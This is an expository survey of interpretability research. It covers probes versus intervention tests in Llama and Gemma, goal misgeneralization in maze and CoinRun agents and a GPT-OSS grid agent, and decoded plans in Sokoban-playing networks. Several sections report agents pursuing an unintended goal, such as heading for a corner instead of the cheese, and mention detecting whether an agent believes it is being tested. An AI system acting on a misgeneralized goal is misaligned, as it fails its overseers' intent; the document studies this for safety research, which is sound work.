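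Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran that test on the same network. They used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols and compared two kinds of linear probe. An unregularized probe is fit to minimize squared error alone. A ridge probe is fit to minimize squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights, which discourages large weights. For each probe, they made the smallest change to the final-layer activations that moved the probe's reading to a new belief. The intervention error is the squared distance between the network's resulting predictions and the correct predictions for the new belief. They tried a range of λ values and kept the one with the lowest intervention error.

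Emneby and colleagues' other test used Llama-2-7B, a language model, and 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. Probes predicted the birth year from the layer 8 activations at the end of the name. To test a probe's direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the value along that direction in the first person's activations with the second person's value. If Llama used this direction for birth years, its predicted decade should have moved toward the 1980s.

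For comparison, they also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from the outcomes of interventions instead of from decoding accuracy.

| Test | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden process | Unregularized probe | 9.46×10⁻⁵ | 0.214 | 1.16×10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Hidden process | Ridge probe | 3.99×10⁻³ | 1.95×10⁻³ | 5.10 | 28.9° |
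| Hidden process | DAS | 3.21×10⁻³ | 1.88×10⁻³ | 9.72 | 0° |
| Birth year | Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Birth year | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On the hidden process, the unregularized probe's decoding error was about 42 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but its intervention error was about 110 times larger. Edits made with the unregularized probe had almost no effect on the network's predictions. On birth years, its intervention error was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved that error and pointed in nearly the same direction that DAS found, although it was trained only to decode.

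Testing a probe on new data does not reliably reveal that it has found a direction the model doesn't use. The test worked for birth years, where the unregularized probe's error rose from 0.05 on the people it was trained on to 0.38 on others, while the ridge probe's error barely changed (0.27 to 0.28). But on hidden-process sequences left out of training, the unregularized probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe, even though the unregularized probe's direction had no effect.

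### Why the probe picks a quiet direction

The way a probe sets its weights explains this. Emneby and colleagues describe the activations by their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. This lets them find the weight on each direction separately.

For one direction, let z be an input's position along it and f the value of the feature, both measured from their averages over n inputs. The best weight w minimizes

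Σ(w·z − f)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w·(Σz² + λ) = Σz·f. Dividing both sides by n gives

w = cov/(σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between z and f, and σ² is the variance along the direction. With λ = 0, this is the unregularized probe, and a direction with very little variance can get a very large weight.

For example, activations might have variance 4 and covariance 2 with the target along one direction, and variance 10⁻⁶ and covariance 10⁻⁵ along another. Without regularization, the probe's weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁶ = 10, so it points almost entirely along the low-variance direction. But that direction contributes little to the probe's readings, because activations typically vary along it by only 0.001, which changes the reading by 0.01. Variation along the first direction typically changes the reading by 1. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become about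 0.5 and 0.001, and the probe points along the first direction instead.

This also explains why steering fails. The smallest edit that raises the unregularized probe's reading by 1 moves the activations by 0.005 along the first direction, which is 1/400 of the usual variation there, and by 0.1 along the quiet direction, which is 100 times the usual variation there. If the network uses only the first direction, its output will hardly change, even though the probe's reading changes a lot. The corresponding edit for the ridge probe moves the activations by about 2 along the first direction, which is about the usual variation.

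A low-variance direction can covary with the feature by chance alone. If a direction is unrelated to the feature, their covariance in a sample of n people is typically about σ·σf/√n, where σ and σf are the standard deviations of the direction and the feature, so the direction's unregularized weight is about σf/(σ√n). With 8,000 people and birth years scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a direction with variance 10⁻⁶ would get a weight of about 11. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of their principal components. With 4,096 weights and only 8,000 people, an unregularized probe could account for about half the variance of birth years assigned at random.

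Chance can't be the reason in the hidden process, because the data include every sequence. There, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 percent of the probe's squared weight. Variation this small could come from rounding or from the network's normalization step, and Emneby and colleagues leave its origin open. This makes the hidden process an extreme example, so the birth-year test is probably a better guide to ordinary probes.

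Jiang reports a similar problem in the pretrained network Mamba-130M. The probes used rescaled activations, and converting their weights back to the original scale can favor directions along which the activations barely vary. One parity probe ended up on a direction with no more variance than a random direction. Deleting that direction reduced accuracy by 0.02 percent, but removing a larger set of directions from the same layer eliminated 89 percent of above-chance accuracy.

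### Does a better probe find what the network uses?

Many directions that have no effect on their own might still have one together. To check this, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search for an effective direction within the 100 principal components that carried the most weight in the unregularized birth-year probe. They found none, though these components held only 35 percent of the probe's squared weight. The same search on the hidden process covered over 99.9 percent of the squared weight and also found none.

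As λ grows, ridge regression's weights become proportional to covariance with the feature, so a direction unrelated to the feature gets almost no weight however much it varies. The birth-year probe largely ignored Llama's strongest principal component, even though that component had about 6,700 times as much variance as the probe's own direction. Intervention error fell as λ increased, then rose again when the penalty became too large.

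The derivation shows why unregularized probes tend to go wrong, but not that ridge probes will find the right direction. The evidence for that comes from two experiments. In the birth-year test, the best directions still left an intervention error of 6.4 to 7.1, equivalent to about 25 years. Some of that error may arise because Llama hasn't learned everyone's birth year, and some because it uses more than one direction. Emneby and colleagues tested only one language model. They also chose λ on the same data they used to report the results, although choosing from about a dozen values is unlikely to cause much overfitting.

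The chance of each next symbol is 0.114 + 0.659·b, so the three beliefs determine the next-symbol probabilities, and vice versa. Editing the final layer may therefore have changed the network's prediction directly, rather than a belief it uses to compute the prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem in larger models by steering along directions that change the belief but keep the implied next-token prediction the same. These edits had a distinctive effect on the models' later activations. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers trained a transformer on interacting agents and replaced its beliefs about them with beliefs from another sequence. It then predicted that other sequence almost as well as it normally would. These results make it more plausible that transformers use beliefs of this kind, but they don't show whether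 the network Emneby and colleagues studied does.

### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

A probe can also point in a direction that matters while giving much of its weight to features that don't. Tiwari and colleagues decomposed a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features. Ablating the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's "True" or "False" answers flipped at least twice as many answers as ablating features that ranked high only for the probe.

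Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of the answers. Removing just 16 shared features flipped 12.1 percent, while removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6.8 percent. The aligned features had less effect on the answers even though they made up more of the activations' length (13.9 percent, against 5.7 percent for the shared ones) and removing them changed the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the shared ones did.

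Alignment is a poor guide partly because it ignores how active a feature is. Tiwari and colleagues flipped 17.6 percent of answers by ablating 16 features chosen by combining alignment with activity. A feature that is aligned but barely active resembles the quiet direction above, where the probe's weight was large but the activations hardly varied.

The main analysis excluded a second truth probe because the features that ranked as most important changed with the strength of regularization. The probe was between 98 and 100 percent accurate on its training data at every strength tested. But at the strongest setting, only about 4 of its top 30 features were also in the top 30 of the unregularized version. Emneby and colleagues derived their formula for probes that predict a number, not for classifiers like this one, but here too probes with almost the same accuracy relied on very different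 features.

The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller in a stricter test. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and the probe-only features 8.5 percent. The experiment covers only one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations.

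It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In one test of 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features drive the answer. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so the ablation flipped 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones, a less striking difference. The features may make the model more likely to answer "True" regardless of what it represents about the facts.

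### When nobody knows the right output

Tiwari and colleagues only counted the answers that changed after each ablation, so they did not need to know what the ablated model should have answered. This makes their method easy to apply, but a changed answer shows only that the features affect the output, not that they affect it in the way their supposed meaning implies.

Emneby and colleagues did test this, which required knowing the correct output after every edit. They could calculate it for the hidden process and look it up for birth years. Choosing λ by intervention error, as they advise, requires the same knowledge. For many features of an agent, such as its goal or whether it believes it is being tested, nobody has a formula for what the agent should do when the feature changes. Researchers could choose the λ that produces the behavior they expect, but then they would be assuming part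 of what they want to find out.

Neither study tested its directions off-distribution. The hidden-process data stopped at eight symbols, the birth years all fell in one century, and the truth study used the same twelve sets of statements throughout.

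## A maze-solving network that sometimes ignores its goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward, and then tested them after changing one thing about the environment. In one experiment, the agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still moved through the maze competently, but it often went to the corner instead of the cheese.

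Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent stays capable in the new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is if it was pursuing some reward and if it was following an arbitrary policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second (lower means more probable). For an agent that got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69, so the definition correctly classifies this as a capability failure.

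In training, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn nearly the same reward, so the reward does little to determine which behavior the network learns. The definition also covers only behavior, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that runs to the corner because it failed to register the cheese from one that represents the cheese and runs to the corner anyway.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

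Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these networks, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and chooses each move from an image of the whole maze. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly lines up with the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and inspected the channels by eye. In 11 of them, the positive values moved with the cheese.

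To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the activations in them with ones from another maze. This is resample ablation, except that they controlled where the cheese was in the other maze. They measured the effect at the decision square, the fork where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. If the channels carry the cheese's location and nothing else, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have no effect. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the network act as if the cheese had moved there.

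Across 200 mazes, the network's preferred action changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Moving the cheese does not always call for a different action, so 100 percent is not the right benchmark for the 40 percent figure. Both locations may lie in the same direction from the fork, or the network may be heading for the corner either way.

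Under the hypothesis, the 11 percent should be zero. Either the channels also carry other information that affects the action, such as the layout of the walls, or the copied values are inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations. So some of the 40 percent is probably unrelated to the cheese too. A second measurement suggests the problem is larger. For 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, then repeated the test with 11 other channels chosen at random.

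| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese's location differed, which supports the hypothesis. But 70 percent of their effect remained when the location was the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they expected, and suggest that they may have picked channels with large effects of every kind. The measure may also understate the role of the cheese. At most squares, the agent doesn't have to choose between the cheese and the corner. And as the paper describes the procedure, each channel's activations came from a different maze, so in the random condition the 11 channels may have indicated 11 different places.

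### Retargeting the mouse with one activation

A stricter test is to choose a destination and see whether the mouse goes there. Mini and colleagues set a single activation to +5.5 in channel 55, one of the channels that track the cheese, at the grid position corresponding to the chosen square. They left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the chosen square instead of the cheese.

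To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. The score for a square is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it,

(p₁·p₂·…·pₙ)^(1/n),

so long paths are not penalized for their length. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels.

A small difference in these scores, which are not success rates, can mean a large difference in behavior. If every move on a ten-step path had probability 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong turn 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6 percent of the time. The mouse reaches the target more often than that because it can also take a wrong turn and come back.

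Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. If the cheese affected the network's moves only through the 11 channels, editing them should have worked about as well, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because real cheese changes a channel in more than one place, and a single large value may be a poor imitation. But other evidence supports their conclusion. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier online report on the project, describes the effect of zeroing channel 55 as reliable but subtle, which is consistent with the network storing the cheese's location in several places.

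### Knowing where the cheese is and going there

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. The channels could equally represent a fact about where the cheese is, which some later part of the network weighs against the attraction of the corner. Most of the evidence fits this second description better.

Mini and colleagues steered the network using the difference between its activations at one layer when it ran on a maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start. Subtracting this "cheese vector" at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if there were no cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector had no effect. These results suggest that the vector represents cheese at a particular spot, rather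 than how strongly cheese attracts the mouse. A vector for attraction should work wherever the cheese is, and adding it should strengthen the attraction. Adding a vector for cheese at a particular spot would do nothing, since the network can already see the cheese there.

The network also ignored edited locations much as it ignores real cheese. Retargeting worked worse for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in the 11 channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right. The network can therefore represent the cheese in channels that affect its moves and still go to the top-right corner. Whether the cheese's location changes the action depends on the maze, and an average over mazes hides this.

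Mini and colleagues made a second vector from mazes with and without a path to the top right corner. Adding it drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away.

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a different network on the same maze game. Their probes detected cheese at one square almost perfectly in most layers. When they removed the last convolutional layer, the mouse still solved the 20 test mazes, but more slowly. The network could still have used the decoded cheese information, because a connection around the removed layer carries earlier activations forward. The probe had done poorly on that layer's own output but almost perfectly on the output combined with those earlier activations.

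### Predicting the choice from the maze

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of just over 5,000 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside its training region, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. Mini and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to see how much better they could predict the outcome from a few distances.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
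| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right region | 77.5% |
| Two distances from the decision square to the cheese: steps and straight line | 75.9% |
| Both of those, plus straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | 82.4% |
| Six distances | 84.1% |

The mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was farther away or farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues also concluded that straight-line distance from the decision square matters independently. That would be odd, because an efficient maze-solver's choices should depend only on the number of steps. But leaving this distance out lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 points. When they fitted the same regression to 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the weight on straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in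 one. The other two distances had the expected sign in all 13. The evidence that distance from the corner matters is therefore much stronger.

All of these distances are properties of the maze, so anyone could measure them on the image without examining the network's activations. Mini and colleagues did not test whether adding activations would better predict whether the mouse chooses the cheese or the corner in a given maze. The cheese channels probably would not have helped much, because they encode the cheese's location, which the distances already reflect. To improve on the distances, researchers would need an internal variable closer to the choice itself. The internal analysis did predict the effects of interventions, such as where the mouse would go after an edit to channel 55.

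### An "up" signal that stops leading to the cheese

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looks for such a variable in the same network. It starts with two mazes that differ by a single wall, so the mouse should go up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, differed sharply between the two. In mazes like those used in training, when these activations added up to more than 30, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up, and the mouse went up.

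When the cheese was outside its training region, a total above 30 usually did not mean that the cheese was up, but the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time. When channel 73, the matching channel for "right", was high at a decision square in the unfamiliar mazes, the mouse went right 98 percent of the time. Going right led to the cheese in about a third of those cases and to the corner in the rest.

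A researcher with only the training mazes could have labeled channel 121 "the cheese is up", and a probe would have confirmed it. The label would have been wrong in the same way as the label "red" for h1 in the first building. Outside the training distribution, the channel no longer tracked the cheese but was still related to the action.

An intervention supports this. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful, the unmodified network found the cheese 40 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when channel 121 was set to zero. Zero is a reasonable replacement value because the channel is often close to zero. The result doesn't show that zeroing the channel helps in mazes generally, because an upward push was likely to do harm in these mazes.

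This is the clearest case in which the network's internals help explain its wrong turns, though the explanation is limited. Channel 121 lies just before the layers that choose the action, so it predicts the action partly because its signal is already close to the final choice. The channel doesn't explain why its signal points to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. One guess in the post is that the network first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn to go to the cheese, and training ended before the first behavior was gone.

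### CoinRun, where the value estimate gives the wrong answer

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result for a separately trained agent. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained another agent, which got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels. A program with no visual input that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

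The CoinRun agent has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate guides the actor's training but isn't used to choose actions afterward. Because this estimate might reveal the agent's goal, Langosco and colleagues checked it on 950 images. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

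The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, so an actor with the same goal should stop there. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall, and in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. The estimate correctly suggested that the agent would ignore the coin, but it was wrong about where the agent would stop. Like h2 in the door example, the estimate was correlated with the action in training but did not control it.

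The remedies that worked for CoinRun did not require knowing what the agent represents. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method that builds two candidate rewards from unlabeled images of new levels, and a person then chooses between them. Their agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective instead. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best achievable reward, and the paper proves that goal misgeneralization cannot occur if training minimizes expected regret in the worst case. Current regret-based methods reduced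 the problem in grid worlds but did not always find a policy that achieves this minimum.

### Predicting goals from training history

Behavior alone may not be enough to predict which goal an agent will pursue. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's behavior in a new environment from its past actions, assuming that a world model guides the agent. Evidence from inside the agent could in principle narrow the range that these bounds leave open. The most successful recent attempt at prediction uses the agent's training history instead.

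Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. They trained many of the agents in two stages, with a different goal in each. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. They scored each object based on some of an agent's choices, and for 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

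They then predicted the choices from training history alone. In their model, an object's score is the sum of the values of its color and its shape, and training on an object raises both values until the score reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and all features learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the second stage uses a black cross, it already scores 2, so black and cross gain only 1 each, leaving red at 2, black at 1 and cross at 3. Given a red ring and a black ring, the agent is e^(2−1), or about 2.7, times as likely to go to the red one, even though its latest training rewarded only a black object.

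The real agents showed these effects. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature that appeared in both stages grew stronger, which left less value for the new feature to gain. The full model also allows agents to learn about different features at different speeds. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests.

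Shape usually influenced these agents more than color did, but this isn't true of all agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young's model also makes the same prediction for any two agents with the same training history, so only the agents' behavior or activations could reveal a difference between them.

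### A decoded map in a language-model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did look at activations. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, read a text version of a grid and moved one square at a time toward a goal. They trained nonlinear probes to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. The probes identified about 70 percent of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

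The agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5 percent of the time and on the real grid about 87 percent of the time (averaged over grid sizes), so the map was a worse predictor of its moves overall. But the map may help explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent sometimes followed an inaccurate picture of the grid. Some wrong moves, though, would match a blurred map by chance.

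Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, using grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer at the positions the probes read had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the action. The map may therefore be a by-product of reading the grid, and the agent's moves may depend on information stored elsewhere.

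Like the mouse, the agent sometimes moved toward something other than its goal. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The probes could label a square only as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid, so no one could have predicted these detours from the decoded map.

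## Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

In agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have decoded the route the agent is about to take, often dozens of moves ahead. The channels in the maze network held the cheese's location, but those experiments did not decode the mouse's upcoming route.

A Sokoban player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

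The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network design that Guez and other researchers published in 2019. It stores activations after each move and uses them to choose the next one. In the main version, each of three layers has 32 channels laid out like the board, with one number per square in each channel. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, in passes called ticks. A layer updates a square mostly from the three-by-three block around it, so most information spreads one square at a time. Training rewards the agent for pushing boxes onto targets and for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step.

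In reinforcement learning, planning usually means trying out actions in an explicit world model before choosing one. MuZero, a game-playing system, searches through possible futures this way. The DRC is model-free, meaning it has no explicit world model, yet it outperforms MuZero at Sokoban. It also solves more levels if researchers make it stand still for a few steps before its first move. This behavior looks like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce it.

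In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in the activations of a network that plays Sokoban. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions and evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and if these sequences influence its moves.

### A direction for every square

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent that solved 97.3 percent of new levels. They then trained linear probes to predict two features of each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either feature is "never" if the agent doesn't do this again. Unlike the location of the cheese, these features depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the game.

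Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe could be very accurate without predicting any moves. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and have a maximum of 1. The table gives the range of scores over the four directions, including those for a baseline probe that was given the contents of the square in the agent's input.

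| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next direction | 0.72–0.80 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.80–0.84 | 0–0.23 |
| Box's next direction | 0.80–0.90 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.81–0.88 | 0–0.31 |

A baseline probe that was also given the eight neighboring squares scored only 0.33 to 0.35 for the agent and 0.40 to 0.42 for boxes. This baseline is easier to beat than the untrained network in the Othello study because it never receives the whole board. But the scores from probing the network also rose during training, so the network's structure alone does not explain them.

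The network seems to store its plan as a record of what will happen at each square, not as an ordered list of moves. If it stored a list, a probe should have been able to predict the action the network would take in two steps, or in ten. But probes given a layer's activations for the whole board predicted these actions only slightly better than probes given the raw input.

### Plans that improve while the agent waits

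Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded directions predicted its later moves more accurately. In hand-built levels, the decoded routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Some routes changed after reaching a dead end, or when two boxes were heading for the same target. Bush and colleagues take these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans, but we can't tell from chosen examples how often this happens.

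A test with corridors gives firmer evidence. One box and target are next to each other at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without extra time, but it needed three extra steps to solve half of those with 14-square corridors. This would be expected if the plan has to spread back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

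The agent also gets extra time to plan by making moves that don't affect the boxes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first few steps of a level, despite the penalty for each step. The F1 score of the decoded box plan averaged 51 percent when a circle began, compared with 68 percent at similar times in other games, and it then improved faster than usual. Making the agent stand still for six steps before it could move removed about three quarters of the early circles.

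The circles are therefore related to the state of the plan, but researchers can't use this to forecast them, because they can calculate an F1 score only after they know what the agent did. A probe trained to detect from the activations whether the agent was walking in a circle scored only 31 percent.

### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The routes led the agent to the boxes in half of the levels and led a box to its target in the other half. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then steered it with the probes' weight vectors. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had moved that way.

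An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. Each figure below is an average over five probes and 200 levels. The controls used random vectors of similar length.

| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
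| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's routes. Their success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points, so some of them must have worked often. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route makes the agent avoid it. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long route, success fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes'. The box result in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever worked, is therefore the most convincing evidence that the content of the plan matters.

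The results also show again that the most accurate probe isn't always the best one to use for interventions. Box probes were most accurate in layer 2, but box interventions worked best in layer 3. In a version of the network with nine layers and one tick, box interventions worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the layer 8 probe was slightly more accurate.

Another set of interventions improved the agent's play. The agent solved none of 200 new corridor levels without extra time. Bush and colleagues added a vector at the corridor's entrance that represents the agent stepping in, a vector that represents pushing the first box aside, or both. The agent then solved levels it otherwise failed. Damage to the network could cause a detour, but it is unlikely to make the agent solve puzzles.

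The agent vector was highly successful in layer 2, where the box vector was no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the agent vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that, in layer 2 or just after it, the network checks for conflicts between its plans, so a planned step into the corridor can still change where the box goes.

### Reading the plan without a probe

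A probe combines many channels, some of which may only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected all 96 channels of their DRC network one by one. They could read many of them without a probe. For example, a square is strongly active in a "box right" channel if the agent will push a box right from there. They labeled 20 channels for box moves, 10 for agent moves and 29 that combine several directions, and they call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold the agent's next action, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

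Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box will move right across a square and another will later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over, and then the activation passes to a short-term channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels carry the plan from one step to the next by setting the channels' stored values to zero. The network then recomputed those channels from the current image and its other activations, so they could still respond to the current board but lost what they had held from earlier steps.

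| Channels cleared | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Clearing path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the same number of other channels. Clearing whole groups also avoids the problem of duplicate channels, which would be serious here because the network has several channels for each direction.

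Despite the 10.5 percent figure, some of the other channels strongly influence the agent's moves. Editing the eight next-action channels, which are in this group, changed the agent's move almost every time. Clearing their memory does little harm, probably because the network recomputes the next action at each step. The ablation shows where the network stores its plan, but finding out what controls a move requires a different test.

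### Channels that matter only while the agent is walking

For that test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels at 10,000 moments in ordinary levels and counted how often they could make the agent take a different action of their choosing. They compared the results with the best scores for the probes in their 2024 study.

| What was edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | 98.9–99.7% |
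| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels come just before the output, so their high scores are weak evidence of planning. The channels did only slightly better than the probe for boxes, with overlapping margins of error, but the difference was much larger for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight the probes give to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

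The probe scores are also best-case figures. The 2024 study tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The average over directions was 49.3 percent for boxes and 7.1 percent for the agent. The averages are lower partly because the agent tended to ignore an edit that would have trapped a box against a wall. The box plan affects the agent's moves, but other information in the network can override it.

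According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent-movement channels scored lower because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it and move down. The network gets this move from the box plan by copying "box down" into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The next-action channels also receive the box plan directly, so changing the agent channel during a push leaves the box plan's instruction in place. When the agent is walking toward a box, there is no push to copy, and the agent channels compute the route.

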